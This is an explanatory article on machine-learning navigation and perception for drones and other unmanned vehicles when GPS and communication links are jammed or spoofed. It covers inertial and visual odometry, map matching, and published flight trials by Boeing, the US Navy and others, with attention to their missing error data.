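# Machine learning for unmanned systems that operate without satellite navigation or communications: how it works, how it fails and who answers for it

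## What an unmanned system loses when signals are denied

An unmanned system is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no crew on board. Whether a remote operator or its own software steers it, it normally depends on two radio services. Satellite navigation supplies its position and the exact time, and a data link carries sensor images to the operator and commands back. An opponent with the right transmitters can block both. Armed forces and their suppliers are therefore moving the work of these services into software on the vehicle. Much of that software now comes from machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules.

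Military planners treat signal denial as part of anti-access and area denial, or A2/AD. *Chairman Explains Joint Operational Access Concept in Blog*, a US Defense Department news article from 2012, summarises the American definitions. Anti-access threats are usually long-range and are meant to stop a force from entering a region by air or sea. Area denial uses shorter-range means to hamper a force that is already there. Missiles, air defences and electronic attack can serve both purposes. Electronic attack creates a denied environment when it makes satellite navigation, radio links or both unusable. A2/AD and denied environments overlap only in part, because an opponent can defend a coast with missiles while GPS still works above it, and jamming also reaches places that nobody is defending.

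### Jamming and spoofing

GPS is the American member of a family of global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). According to GAO's *GPS Alternatives* (2022), a review by the US Congress's audit office, it had 31 satellites, each broadcasting its position and the time. A receiver works out how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is inexact, so it has four unknowns to solve for (three coordinates and the clock error) and needs at least four satellites:

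ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, sᵢ the satellite's position, x the receiver's position, b the clock error and c the speed of light. A timing error of one microsecond shifts a measured distance by about 300 metres.

Jamming drowns the signal in noise. It takes little power, because the satellites are more than 20,000 kilometres away and their signals are faint on arrival. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026), a CNN report, compares their strength to that of a couple of light bulbs. According to GAO, a one-watt jammer can stop a receiver from tracking the military GPS signal at about two miles and from acquiring it at about ten. Radio power in open space falls with the square of the distance, so noise some 25 times weaker is enough to keep a receiver from regaining a signal it has lost. An aircraft may therefore have to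 fly well clear of a jammer before its position returns. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, drew on about 370,000 flights and found that airliners took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases.

Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one that looks genuine. This works because a receiver computes its position from signal arrival times, so a transmitter that controls the apparent arrival times also controls the computed position. Encryption makes forgery harder, but an attacker can still rebroadcast a delayed copy of a genuine military signal without breaking the code, which GAO describes as meaconing.

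IATA considers spoofing more dangerous to a crew than jamming. Jamming is easy to notice because systems stop receiving, but a spoofed receiver can keep showing a false position with no warning in the cockpit. Pilots can detect spoofing when the map jumps by miles or the clock is wrong, and they fall back on radar, ground beacons and inertial instruments, as Hunt describes. If an unmanned aircraft has also lost contact with its operator, its software must make these checks.

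A data link fails in much the same way when a stronger transmitter occupies its band. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, from November 2026, describes attacks on civil aviation communications systems that delayed flights and put airport safety at risk. For a drone, the serious case is losing satellite navigation and the data link together. In 2011, Iran claimed to have forced an American RQ-170 drone to land by jamming its satellite link and spoofing its GPS receiver. GAO lists the episode among reported examples, but it remains Iran's claim.

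Better radio equipment solves only part of the problem. The US military has been adding a stronger, more securely encrypted GPS signal called M-code, along with antennas that filter out interference from some directions or boost reception from the satellites' direction. GAO concluded that vulnerabilities would remain even after these upgrades. The Defense Department plans to run other sources of position alongside GPS, even when GPS is working, so that each can be checked against the others.

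### How common denial is

The best public figures on GPS loss come from airliners. Aircraft-recorded data that IATA collects from its members show 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The data cover 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025, with about 1.5 million losses. Most of the rise since 2023 came in 2024. The rate barely changed in 2025, though late reports may still raise it.

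Incident reports have risen faster than recorded signal losses. In its annual safety release, IATA (2026) put reported jamming in 2025 at 67% above its 2023 level and reported spoofing at 193% above, while the recorded loss rate rose by about 43% over the same period. Some of the gap may be due to crews becoming more willing to file reports. But the recorded series counts lost signals, and IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing for it, so it could largely miss a real surge in false signals.

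Other 2026 sources agree on the scale. A tracking service cited by Hunt estimates that around 900 flights a day are affected, with most of the disruption in the Middle East and the Black Sea and Baltic regions. Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports of interference in 2025 and 421 more in the first two months of 2026. Less exposed places have also been affected. In November 2026, about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands lost reliable GPS for some twenty minutes, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Dutch air traffic control considered jamming the likely cause, and every aircraft landed safely.

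These numbers measure spillover from interference usually aimed at drones and missiles. IATA names military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. An airliner on a route that skirts a conflict passes through the edge of the affected area, usually for part of one flight. A drone working close to the transmitter is likely to face worse interference, but no comparable public count exists for military drones.

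Vehicles on land and at sea face the same problem. GAO describes incidents off the Chinese coast in 2018 and 2019 in which several ships at once appeared in false locations, some of them far inland. Tunnels and tall buildings also block satellite signals, even when no opponent is interfering. Unlike a fixed-wing aircraft, a ground vehicle can stop while its software works out where it is. Most of the published evidence concerns aircraft, so the findings may not apply to trucks or boats.

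### What has to move on board

Four functions depend, wholly or partly, on the missing signals.

| Function | With signals | Without signals |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring motion | Successive satellite fixes, combined with motion sensors | Accelerometers, gyroscopes and cameras alone |
| Fixing position | Satellite receiver | Comparison of terrain, stars or the magnetic field with stored maps |
| Recognising objects | An operator watching the images, often with software to help | Software on the vehicle |
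| Deciding what to do | Commands from the operator | Preset rules or planning software |

US defence planners, GAO explains, use the term "relative" for technologies that rely on onboard sensors, with no outside signal, to track how far a vehicle has moved from a known starting point. An opponent cannot jam an accelerometer by radio, but each estimate builds on the last, so errors accumulate. Absolute methods determine the vehicle's position on the Earth by observing something outside it. GAO lists accuracies of 10 metres for matching images of landmarks and terrain, 50 metres for sighting stars and satellites, 100 metres for magnetic maps and 500 metres for very-low-frequency radio. These technologies are still in research and development, and each has its own weakness. Cloud, for instance, can hide both the ground and the stars.

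How much software the vehicle needs depends on which signal is lost. If only satellite navigation fails, an operator can still look at the video, recognise a river or a road and steer by it. If only the communications link fails, the aircraft can follow satellite navigation home. When both fail, all four functions have to work on board at once, and an error in one carries into the next. An aircraft that is 200 metres from its computed position will misplace every object it detects, then plan its route around those wrong positions.

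### What machine learning adds

Engineers can write some of this software by hand, such as the equations that turn acceleration into speed. But nobody has managed to write rules that pick out a truck in any given photograph, so for tasks like that engineers use a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The network receives an image as numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step. The last layer produces scores, such as 0.9 for "truck" and 0.1 for "rock".

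Training sets the network's weights. In the most common method, engineers collect examples with known answers, measure how far the network's output is from each answer, and use an algorithm to adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the average error. They repeat this many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, the network instead controls something, often a simulated vehicle, and the algorithm strengthens behaviour that earned a higher numerical reward. Simulation is attractive for aircraft because a virtual crash costs nothing.

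Both methods tune the network to the conditions in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones in which the network is used. Something as ordinary as snow, a new camera or a low sun can cause it. So can training in a simulator, because simulated images and physics never match the real world exactly. Boeing (2024), in slides on autonomy in aviation, lists distribution shift as a cause of degraded performance and calls verification a significant challenge.

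Perception can perform worse outside the laboratory, as it did in flight tests described in a 2026 paper, *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*. The researchers first flew their aircraft against virtual targets, which a script drew into the camera image, so that they could judge the steering separately from the detection. Against a real aircraft, detection was less robust than they had expected, particularly where the background was not clear.

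A network's errors would matter less if its scores gave fair warning of them. That property is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

When a well-calibrated model gives detections a confidence of 0.9, about nine in ten of them are correct. If only six in ten are, the model is overconfident, and any planner that relies on its scores will take risks its designers did not intend. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A less accurate detector can be safer than a more accurate one if its scores are better calibrated, because the rest of the system can discount its doubtful results. But engineers measure calibration on particular data, so a model that is well calibrated on familiar images may not be on unfamiliar ones. *Intelligent Systems Center of Excellence*, a page from HRL Laboratories, a research company that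 Boeing and General Motors own, states that mission-critical use requires developers to quantify and bound a system's behaviour, and that current systems built on deep learning (networks with many layers) fall short of the trust this requires.

### The Boeing Australia project

One Australian project set out to cover nearly all of these functions at once. In September 2019, Boeing announced a partnership with Trusted Autonomous Systems, a government-funded defence research centre (Boeing, 2019). Over the next twelve months, the company would develop and test what it called "cognitive AI algorithms", meant to let an aircraft sense its surroundings despite anti-access measures and navigate in denied environments. The work would examine route planning, location, object identification and the vehicle's behavioural response. Boeing planned to evaluate the results in flight on "autonomous high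 performance jets", but published no performance targets.

The word "cognitive" has no fixed technical meaning in this field. *Cognitive Abilities of Autonomous Aviation Vehicles and Systems* (Kneen, 2018), an inquiry for a US defence information service, uses it broadly for autonomy in unmanned aircraft. A 2020 survey, *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*, applies it more narrowly to software architectures such as Soar and ACT-R, which researchers modelled on human reasoning. In one design from that survey, a conventional planner draws up the mission and a Soar agent handles unforeseen events. Boeing used the word for machine learning. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the word alone how a drone's "cognitive algorithms" work.

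Boeing (2020) reported in September 2020 that, in flight, unmanned aircraft it had trained in simulation detected and classified targets, planned a route on board and coordinated with crewed and uncrewed platforms. Dominguez, in *Boeing Australia makes progress in using AI to ‘teach' UAVs to detect*, counts four unmanned test beds, and Defence Connect's *Army, Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence CRC complete successful AI flight test* adds that the Australian Army took part. The targets were simulated, according to FlightGlobal's *Boeing Australia progresses with AI-enabled UAVs*, which could mean mock-ups on the ground or computer-generated images. The maker of a small electric drone called the Albatross reposted that story under the headline *Boeing Australia progresses with AI-enabled Albatross*, so at least some of the flying was probably on a much slower aircraft than the jets in the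 original plan.

Boeing (2020) announced in July that three jets had taken off, flown in formation and landed autonomously in Queensland that year, at speeds of up to 200 kilometres per hour. Those flights were part of a different project, but the same supplier, RF Designs, supported them, so the two projects are easy to confuse. The jet tests are not evidence about detection or navigation in the project with the research centre.

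Neither the 2019 announcement nor the 2020 statement gives an error rate, the test conditions or the number of trials. Without error rates, "detected and classified" could mean anything from a nearly perfect record to a few good passes. Without the conditions, outsiders cannot tell how far the flights departed from the simulations, and so how much distribution shift the software coped with. The number of trials matters because even ten independent flights with no failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 26%. Boeing may well have measured all of this and kept it private, as companies often do with defence work. A Queensland government page on Trusted Autonomous Systems lists the project as complete under the name "Cognitive ISR" (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), but no technical paper from it appears to be public. Boeing (2023) described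 a later demonstration of similar functions, in which two aircraft searched for and classified objects during a military exercise, but it also gave no error rates, and both aircraft were in contact with their ground station.

The 2020 statement gives the least detail on operating without signals, the problem the project was meant to address. The research centre's chief executive stressed the value of such abilities in a denied environment, but Boeing did not say whether anyone had switched off or jammed satellite navigation or the data link during the flights. It reported results for three of the four aims from 2019 (identification, route planning and response) but none for the fourth, location.

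## Measuring motion with onboard sensors

An aircraft that loses satellite navigation still has sensors that measure its own motion. Accelerometers measure acceleration along three axes, and gyroscopes measure the rate of rotation about them. Together they form an inertial measurement unit, which works in cloud and darkness. Errors accumulate at a rate that depends on how software turns the readings into a position.

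### From acceleration to position

The calculation runs in a loop, often hundreds of times a second:

1. The software adds up the gyroscope readings to get the vehicle's orientation.
2. It uses that orientation to convert the accelerometer readings from the vehicle's own axes to axes fixed to the Earth, and corrects for gravity. The correction is necessary because an accelerometer lying still on a table reads 1 g.
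3. It adds up the accelerations to get velocity, then adds up the velocities to get position.

D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Not Losing Your Way*, a paper on drones that inspect tunnels and shafts, write the second and third steps as

dv/dt = R(a − bₐ) + g

dp/dt = v

where a is the measured acceleration, bₐ the accelerometer's bias, R the rotation from the vehicle's axes to the world's, g the gravity vector, v the velocity and p the position. A bias is a constant offset in a sensor's output. If an uncorrected bias b remains, the velocity error after time t is b·t, and the position error is

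error = ½ · b · t²

An accelerometer bias of one thousandth of gravity, about 0.01 m/s², causes a position error of about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

Gyroscope errors make the position error grow even faster. If the computed orientation is slightly tilted, the software subtracts gravity in the wrong direction and counts part of it as sideways acceleration. A constant gyroscope bias ω makes the tilt grow steadily, so the position error grows with the cube of time, as g·ω·t³/6. For a bias of one degree an hour, the error is about 1.7 metres after one minute and 1.7 kilometres after ten.

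Calibration before take-off removes only part of the sensor bias. While the vehicle stands still, software can average the gyroscope readings and subtract the offset. But a level accelerometer with a small sideways bias gives the same readings as a perfect one on a slight slope, so a single stationary measurement cannot separate bias from tilt. Biases also change with temperature during the flight.

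The ½·b·t² formula fails over longer times because it treats the Earth as flat. On a round Earth, "down" depends on where the vehicle is. As the computed position moves away from the true one, the software also uses a slightly wrong direction for gravity, and this produces a false acceleration back towards the true position. The horizontal error x then follows

d²x/dt² = b − (g/r)·x

where r is the Earth's radius and g the strength of gravity. The error now swings back and forth with a period of about 84 minutes, known as the Schuler period. With the same bias of 0.001 g, it peaks at about 13 kilometres after 42 minutes, where the simple formula gives 31. At ten minutes the two differ by only about 5%.

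This limit does not apply to every error. A constant gyroscope bias produces a position error that grows by an average of about 1.1 kilometres an hour for each hundredth of a degree per hour of bias. Height errors have no such restoring effect. If the computed altitude is too high, the software uses a value for gravity that is too low, which pushes the estimate higher still. Aircraft therefore use a barometer or another altimeter to keep the height estimate steady.

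### Adding a camera

Visual-inertial odometry combines the inertial measurements with camera images. The software picks out features, which are small patches such as corners or road markings that it can find again in the next image. It then matches them between frames and works out what camera movement would explain how they shifted.

The geometry rests on one constraint. A point on the ground and the two camera positions from which it was photographed form a triangle, so the two lines of sight and the line between the cameras must lie in one plane:

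uᵢᵀ [t]ₓ R uⱼ = 0

Here uᵢ and uⱼ are the directions to the same point in the two images, R is now the rotation between the two camera positions, t is the direction of travel, and [t]ₓ is the matrix that computes a cross product with t. Each matched feature gives one such equation. Some matches will be wrong, so the software repeatedly solves for R and t from small random samples of the matches and keeps the solution that fits the most matches.

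A single camera gives the direction of travel but not the distance, because the images would be the same if the scene and the movement were both ten times larger. Accelerometers measure in metres per second squared, so they can supply the missing scale. The camera in turn limits the growth of inertial error.

A filter combines the two. D'Angelo and colleagues use an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of position, velocity, orientation and sensor biases, along with a measure of how uncertain each one is. The inertial readings predict where the vehicle should be, and hence where each feature should appear in the next image. The filter compares the prediction with the image and corrects the estimate. For a single quantity, the rule is

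new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

K = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₘ²)

where σₚ and σₘ are the uncertainties of the prediction and the measurement. If the prediction is uncertain by 3 metres and the measurement by 1, K is 0.9 and the estimate moves nine tenths of the way to the measurement. The full filter applies the same rule to all its quantities at once. It also adjusts the biases, because a steady mismatch between prediction and image is evidence of a sensor offset.

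The position and heading estimates still drift. Gravity is a constant reference for which way is down, but the images and inertial readings contain no such reference for the vehicle's position on the Earth or its compass heading. A heading error of one degree puts an aircraft about 17 metres to the side for every kilometre it flies. Developers usually state drift as a percentage of distance flown. Removing it requires an outside reference, such as a stored map.

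### What is learned and what is not

Machine learning is used mainly to process the images. Neural networks can now find features, match them, assign each match a confidence weight and estimate the three-dimensional shape of a scene. Engineers still write the equations of motion, the camera geometry and usually the filter or optimiser by hand. The filter in D'Angelo's drone is written entirely by hand.

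Hand-designed image matching can still outperform learned matching. In *Evaluation of Image Matching Methods for Visual Odometry on UAVs* (2026, first presented in 2024), Spagnolo, Čehovin Zajc and Dobrevski tested five matching methods on simulated flights over Ljubljana, Graz and Venice with a camera pointing straight down. RoMa, a learned method that tries to match every pixel, gave the most accurate paths. SIFT, a hand-designed method from 2004, came second, ahead of three other learned methods. Two of those three found few matches when the camera turned by more than 45 degrees between images.

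Distribution shift is a likely reason. Most benchmarks for visual odometry use forward-facing cameras that are mounted on a car or held by hand, and these rarely rotate about their line of sight. A downward-facing camera rotates this way whenever the aircraft turns. The researchers also gave every method the true distance between images, so the results reflect how well the methods handled matching and direction, but not scale.

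### Where the camera stops helping

The filter can only use features it can track. Smooth sand, snow or a blank wall may have too few, and a ploughed field may have many that look alike. The estimate then depends on the inertial sensors alone, and its error again grows with the square or cube of time.

NASA has documented an accident of this kind on Mars, where there is no satellite navigation and radio signals take too long for anyone to steer an aircraft from Earth. Its Ingenuity helicopter computed its velocity from inertial sensors, an altimeter and a downward-facing camera. Engineers had designed the system for flat ground with plenty of pebbles, but on its 72nd and last flight, in January 2024, the helicopter was over steep and nearly featureless sand ripples. It climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend. About 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation system could no longer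 find enough features to track, and by 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact.

NASA's investigators thought navigation errors most likely caused Ingenuity to touch down with a high horizontal speed. In their account, the helicopter hit the slope of a ripple and tipped over, and the sudden movement snapped its rotor blades. An accelerometer bias of 0.001 g would have added only about 0.1 m/s to the velocity error in those last twelve seconds, so something larger must have contributed, such as a tilt error or false matches. Ingenuity's feature tracking was hand-designed, but a neural network would have received the same images of bare sand.

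D'Angelo and colleagues had a drone add visual features to its surroundings. When their software detects that the images no longer constrain the drone's position well, the drone drops small markers on the floor or dabs marks on a wall with a sponge. In corridor tests, the combined method reduced position error by about 35% compared with ordinary visual-inertial odometry. However, they tested each configuration only five times, and an external motion-capture system guided the drone's flight. The method suits tunnels and tanks but would be impractical for an aircraft crossing a desert at 100 km/h.

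Water poses a different problem because its visible texture, though often plentiful, moves. If the software treats the sea surface as fixed while the patterns it tracks drift at 1 m/s, the position error grows by 3.6 kilometres an hour. In its call for proposals *Optically-Aided, Non-Global Positioning System (GPS) for Aircraft Navigation Over Water*, the US Navy's SBIR programme asked companies to find optical features of the ocean and the surrounding environment that could serve as references. In *ScanEagle Secondary Controller*, Monarrez, Lukefahr and Morishita (2021) suggest using maps of the Earth's magnetic field where there are no recognisable visual features.

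Motion is harder to measure from images at higher altitudes, even over good terrain. Parallax, the apparent shift of an object when the observer moves, is inversely proportional to distance. In the simulated images that Spagnolo and colleagues used, moving one metre sideways shifts the ground by about four pixels from 150 metres up, but by only a fifth of a pixel from 3,000 metres. At 3,000 metres, a tilt of 0.02 degrees also shifts the middle of the image by a fifth of a pixel. A small matching error can therefore badly distort the computed direction of travel. Comparing images taken further apart increases the shift, but less of the same ground appears in both.

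Rotation remains measurable, because turning the camera by one degree shifts the image by about eleven pixels at any height. *ROVO* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate the camera's orientation without estimating its position. On real flight images taken from higher up or with a narrower field of view, its rotation error was 20% to 69% lower than that of the next-best method in each test. Orientation alone does not give an aircraft's position, but it could help limit the fast-growing error from gyroscope bias.

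Flat ground is also a problem because the usual equations no longer have a unique answer when all the visible points lie close to a single plane. Engineers can instead use a homography, a formula meant for flat scenes. In the Ljubljana images, this reduced the average rotation error of one learned matcher, MASt3R, from 1.04 to 0.11 degrees.

### Long flights over large areas

Short tests may not show how drift develops over a long flight. Spagnolo, Dobrevski and Skočaj (2026) compared five systems for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) in *Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage*. SLAM systems build a map while they track the camera, and most can also perform loop closure, which means recognising a place from earlier in the flight and using it to correct the path in between. Of the five, ORB-SLAM3 relies on hand-designed features and the other four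 use neural networks. The researchers gave them images from a single downward-facing camera, with no inertial data.

| Footage | Lowest average error | Highest average error |
|---|---|---|
| Short drone flights at 110–120 m | 0.53% (MASt3R-SLAM) | 6.34% (VGGT-SLAM 2.0) |
| Short drone flights at 80–130 m, varied terrain | 2.24% (DPVO) | 4.23% (MASt3R-SLAM) |
| Simulated city flights of 57–84 km | 1.82% (DROID-SLAM) | 4.20% (ORB-SLAM3) |
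| Helicopter flights of 4.6–37 km, mostly rural | 6.61% (ORB-SLAM3) | 18.36% (MASt3R-SLAM) |

*Average horizontal error as a share of path length, over the runs that each system completed.*

A different system came first on each kind of footage, and the winner on the first set came last on two others. A developer who tested only over a built-up area would have picked a system that does badly over uniform valleys. Height estimates were poor almost everywhere on the long routes, with vertical errors above 100 metres in 29 of the 34 completed runs on the city and helicopter footage.

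The helicopter data also show that percentage error on a short flight is a poor guide to percentage error on a long one. On a 4.6-kilometre stretch, DPVO had an error of 0.19%, or about 9 metres. On a 28.5-kilometre route from the same collection, its error was 10.48%, or about 3 kilometres. If drift were proportional to distance, the error on the longer route would have been about 54 metres.

Loop closure did little to help. VGGT-SLAM 2.0 missed places that the aircraft had revisited, and rejected 66 of the 71 candidates it found in the city footage. MASt3R-SLAM wrongly accepted some pairs of images taken hundreds of metres apart. On many missions an aircraft would not cross its own path anyway.

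Before measuring the errors, the researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled each computed path to fit the true one as closely as possible. An aircraft in flight cannot make this correction because it does not know its true path, so its errors could be much larger. Adding other sensors would reduce the errors, since inertial sensors would supply scale and steady the orientation, and an altimeter would help with height. The researchers conclude that camera-only methods need these sensors, along with matching against reference images, to navigate reliably. Weight and power are also obstacles. All the tests ran on a data-centre graphics processor, and the most demanding systems used up to about 30 gigabytes of its memory, far more than a small drone can usually carry.

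### The ScanEagle trial over the Pacific

In 2026, the US Naval Postgraduate School and the company Rhoman Aerospace tested visual-inertial odometry over the sea, one of its hardest settings. They installed Rhoman's AltNav system on a ScanEagle, a small fixed-wing surveillance drone made by Boeing's subsidiary Insitu. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site that cites the school, reports that the drone flew for six hours near San Clemente Island, off California, following set routes at several altitudes a few kilometres from land. Rhoman adapted how its software combines sensor data to allow for moving waves.

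The team simulated the loss of both GPS and the operator's link. AltNav then estimated the aircraft's position, and the school's autonomy software, called CAA, used that estimate to fly the planned mission from waypoint to waypoint. The researchers could still supervise the aircraft and step in if necessary.

Rhoman states that its system drifted by less than 0.5% of the distance flown. Chip.pl gives the example of 500 metres over 100 kilometres, which is an illustration and not a measured error. If the figure holds, it is a strong result over water, because an aircraft flying at 30 m/s would have an average velocity error of less than 0.15 m/s, which is smaller than the speed of many ocean currents.

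Several missing details could change what the figure means. The team has not disclosed how much of the six hours the drone spent in simulated denial. If the longest stretch was ten minutes, the trial would provide little evidence about performance over an hour. AltNav can work with or without a stored map, and the published account leaves out whether this trial used one. If it did, the 0.5% would not measure odometry alone. The shape of the route also matters. A constant heading error cancels out by the time an aircraft returns to its starting point, so drift measured at the end of a closed circuit can look much better than drift measured at the end of a straight line.

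Detailed results for night flights, heavy rain or rough seas are also missing. The drift figure comes from the system's manufacturer, and neither the error at each moment of the flight nor the measurement method is public. The school has been involved for some time. A photograph in Adames (2025), *Long-Standing Navy Program Accelerates Drone, AI, and Technology Development Under Field Conditions*, shows Rhoman's engineers working on their GPS-denied navigation system at Camp Roberts, California, in May 2025. The next trials will use a larger drone, the JUMP 20, in a wider range of weather and sea conditions.

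### Landing on a moving ship

In October 2026 the US Navy announced that a drone had flown mission tasks and landed on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot (Navy statement in Seapower Magazine, *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships*, 2026). The drone's software uses camera images to recognise the ship's shape and guide the approach, while other algorithms predict how the deck will rise and fall. Engineers first tested the software indoors, over a scale model of a patrol craft.

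Landing on a ship is in one way easier than crossing an ocean, because the drone needs its position relative to the deck and each new image of the ship measures that position again. Errors from earlier in the flight therefore stop mattering. The difficulty is timing. A deck that rises one metre above and falls one metre below its middle position every eight seconds moves at up to 0.8 m/s, and a drone that touches down while the deck is rising lands much harder than one that touches down while it is falling.

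Earlier systems used equipment on the ship to measure the aircraft's relative position. An RQ-8A Fire Scout helicopter drone relied on shipborne radar to land on USS Nashville in 2006, according to TechRadar's *US Navy flies pilotless drone onto pitching ship in GPS-jammed test*. The new method takes the measurement from the aircraft, so the ship doesn't need expensive equipment and the landing no longer depends on a radio link.

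TechRadar's headline claims more than the Navy's official statement, which describes a drone that can land even when satellite navigation is jammed or unavailable but does not specify whether anyone jammed it during the demonstration. The statement also gives no landing accuracy, number of attempts or sea state. The Vanguard USA's *Navy drone lands on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot* points out that the Navy did not name the aircraft, the ship or the date of the test. Operational testing on fleet aircraft is still to come.

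The camera can guide the landing only once the ship is in view. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres in an hour, and a drone without a data link receives no update if the ship changes course. The Navy did not explain in its statement how the drone would find a ship that had moved, or how much drift on the return flight the method could tolerate.

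## Finding position by matching the ground to a map

Drift stays bounded only if the aircraft regularly observes something whose position is already known, because odometry measures changes in position and would fit a path shifted 200 metres to the east just as well. Such an observation gives a position fix, and the largest error is then roughly

error = fix error + drift rate × distance since the last fix

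With 1% drift and a fix accurate to 10 metres every 2 kilometres, the error peaks at about 30 metres, however long the flight lasts. After 50 kilometres without a fix, the error would be about 510 metres.

### Terrain matching in cruise missiles

Cruise missiles used this method long before GPS was available. American engineers began work on terrain contour matching (TERCOM) in the late 1950s, and it entered service on the Tomahawk missile in the 1980s. A radar altimeter measured the missile's height above the ground, and a barometer measured its height above sea level. The difference was the height of the terrain. The computer collected a strip of these heights, compared it with every possible strip in a stored grid and chose the closest match.

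A second system, the digital scene matching area correlator (DSMAC), reduced a camera image of the ground to black and white and looked for the position where the result best overlapped a stored image.

Both methods needed ground with a recognisable pattern. Sea and flat desert barely vary in height, which limited the choice of Tomahawk routes during the 1991 Gulf War. Planners also had to prepare maps of particular strips along each route. Modern systems can use satellite images and terrain data that cover whole regions, but they still need a recognisable pattern.

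### From a camera image to a position fix

The software first uses odometry to choose a search area. The drone system that Sharma (2026), in *NGPS*, describes cuts a square from a satellite image, centred on

search centre = last fix + velocity × time since the last fix

The square is about 90 metres wide. A small square reduces computing time and leaves out distant places that look similar. In flights at 4 m/s, predicting the centre in this way raised the share of successful matches from 64.3%, when the square stayed on the last fix, to 84.7%. But the software cannot find the aircraft's position if that position is outside the square. An aircraft whose odometry drifts by 1% of the distance flown would reach the edge after about 4.5 kilometres without a fix.

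Next, a neural network picks out distinctive points in both images and computes a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises the patch of image around the point, for each. Sharma's system uses 256 numbers per point and up to 2,048 points per image. A second network pairs points with similar descriptors.

Matching a drone image to a satellite image is difficult when they differ in scale and direction. The satellite image has north at the top, while the drone may face any direction and fly at any height. Deng and Sentis (2026), in *AeroMap3D*, trained a small network to estimate both differences so that the software can rotate and resize the map before matching. With this step, a learned matcher called RoMa v2 aligned 99.2% of images in drone footage from Austin, Texas, up from 62.4%. These percentages count geometrically consistent alignments, which may still be in the wrong place.

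Some pairs will still be wrong. The random-sampling check also used in visual odometry removes errors that point in different directions, but errors that agree with each other can survive.

Deng and Sentis found such errors on buildings. Their system takes the height of each matched point from a public terrain model, which records only the bare ground. Every point on the roof of a 20-metre building therefore enters the calculation 20 metres too low. To avoid this, they discard matches that fall inside a building outline on OpenStreetMap, a public map maintained by volunteers. This raised the share of single images located to within 50 metres from 88.2% to 95.7%.

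The fix then goes into the filter that handles the odometry. Many filters first test whether it is plausible. For a single direction, the test is

(fix − prediction)² / (σₚ² + σₘ²) < 3.84

where σₚ is the uncertainty of the predicted position and σₘ that of the fix. If both uncertainties are right, 95% of correct fixes pass. When a fix fails, the software drops it and continues on odometry alone.

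### How a network learns to recognise the same place

A field in July and the same field in January have few pixel values in common. To learn descriptors that survive such changes, a network can train on sets of three images: one image a, an image p of the same place under different conditions, and an image n of somewhere else. Training reduces the loss

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

where d is the distance between two descriptors and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the two images of the same place are closer together than the images of different places, by at least m. Until then, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to pull the first pair together and push the second apart. If a and p come from different seasons, leaf colour won't help to lower the loss, but the layout of the roads will. Look-alike places make the most useful n, because the network already separates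 the easy ones.

Networks are easier to train for changes of viewpoint than for changes of season. A computer can turn, resize and warp a single photograph and calculate exactly which points correspond. Deng and Sentis trained their alignment network on views generated from 3,394 satellite scenes in China, and it worked in Texas without retraining. Warping a summer photograph can't show the same ground under snow, so training for seasons requires photographs from different dates or a simulator that imitates them. Deng and Sentis list seasonal change among their system's remaining weaknesses.

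Training data can matter more than the design of the network. *OrthoTrack* (Dhaouadi, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) compared matchers on drone video rendered from a detailed 3D model of Berlin. One matcher, DKM, produced a valid position in only 47% of the sequences, with a typical error of nearly a kilometre. The same design trained on more varied data produced a valid position in all of them, with a typical error of 2.6 metres.

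The viewing angle also matters. The two networks in Sharma's system, SuperPoint and LightGlue, matched 87% of images from cameras pointing straight down, but in the Berlin comparison they produced a valid position in 10% of sequences. Most of the Berlin dataset shows the ground at a slant, so walls fill much of the picture while the map shows roofs.

### How much weight to give a fix

A filter moves its estimate further towards a fix that it treats as more certain. Many systems assign every fix the same uncertainty. Sharma instead computes a confidence score γ for each one:

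γ = 0.4·r + 0.4·c − 0.2·tanh(e/5)

σₘ² = (1 m²) / γ²

Here r is the share of matches that survived the consistency check, c is the matching network's average confidence in them, and e is their misalignment in pixels. The tanh function levels off, so a very large misalignment can't outweigh the other terms. Sharma keeps γ between 0.1 and 0.8, which puts the uncertainty of a fix between 10 metres and 1.25 metres.

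Over five flights, this weighting reduced the root-mean-square error to 2.94 metres, from 3.29 metres with a fixed uncertainty. A simpler rule that discarded every fix with a score below 0.5 gave 3.11 metres. However, its largest error was 8.14 metres, compared with 7.82 for the fixed uncertainty and 6.87 for the weighting. Odometry alone had an error of 10.37 metres, so most of the improvement came from having a map at all.

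All three components of the score measure how well the image fits the chosen patch of map, but not whether another patch would fit equally well. Along a street of identical houses, a match that is off by one house could score highly on all three.

A wrong fix with a high score can cause lasting errors. Suppose an aircraft has gone some time without a fix. Its predicted position happens to be correct, but the filter gives it an uncertainty of 15 metres. A false match then puts the aircraft 20 metres from that position, which is close enough to pass the plausibility test.

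| | False fix with the highest score | False fix with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned uncertainty | 1.25 m | 10 m |
| Estimate moves by | 19.9 m | 13.8 m |
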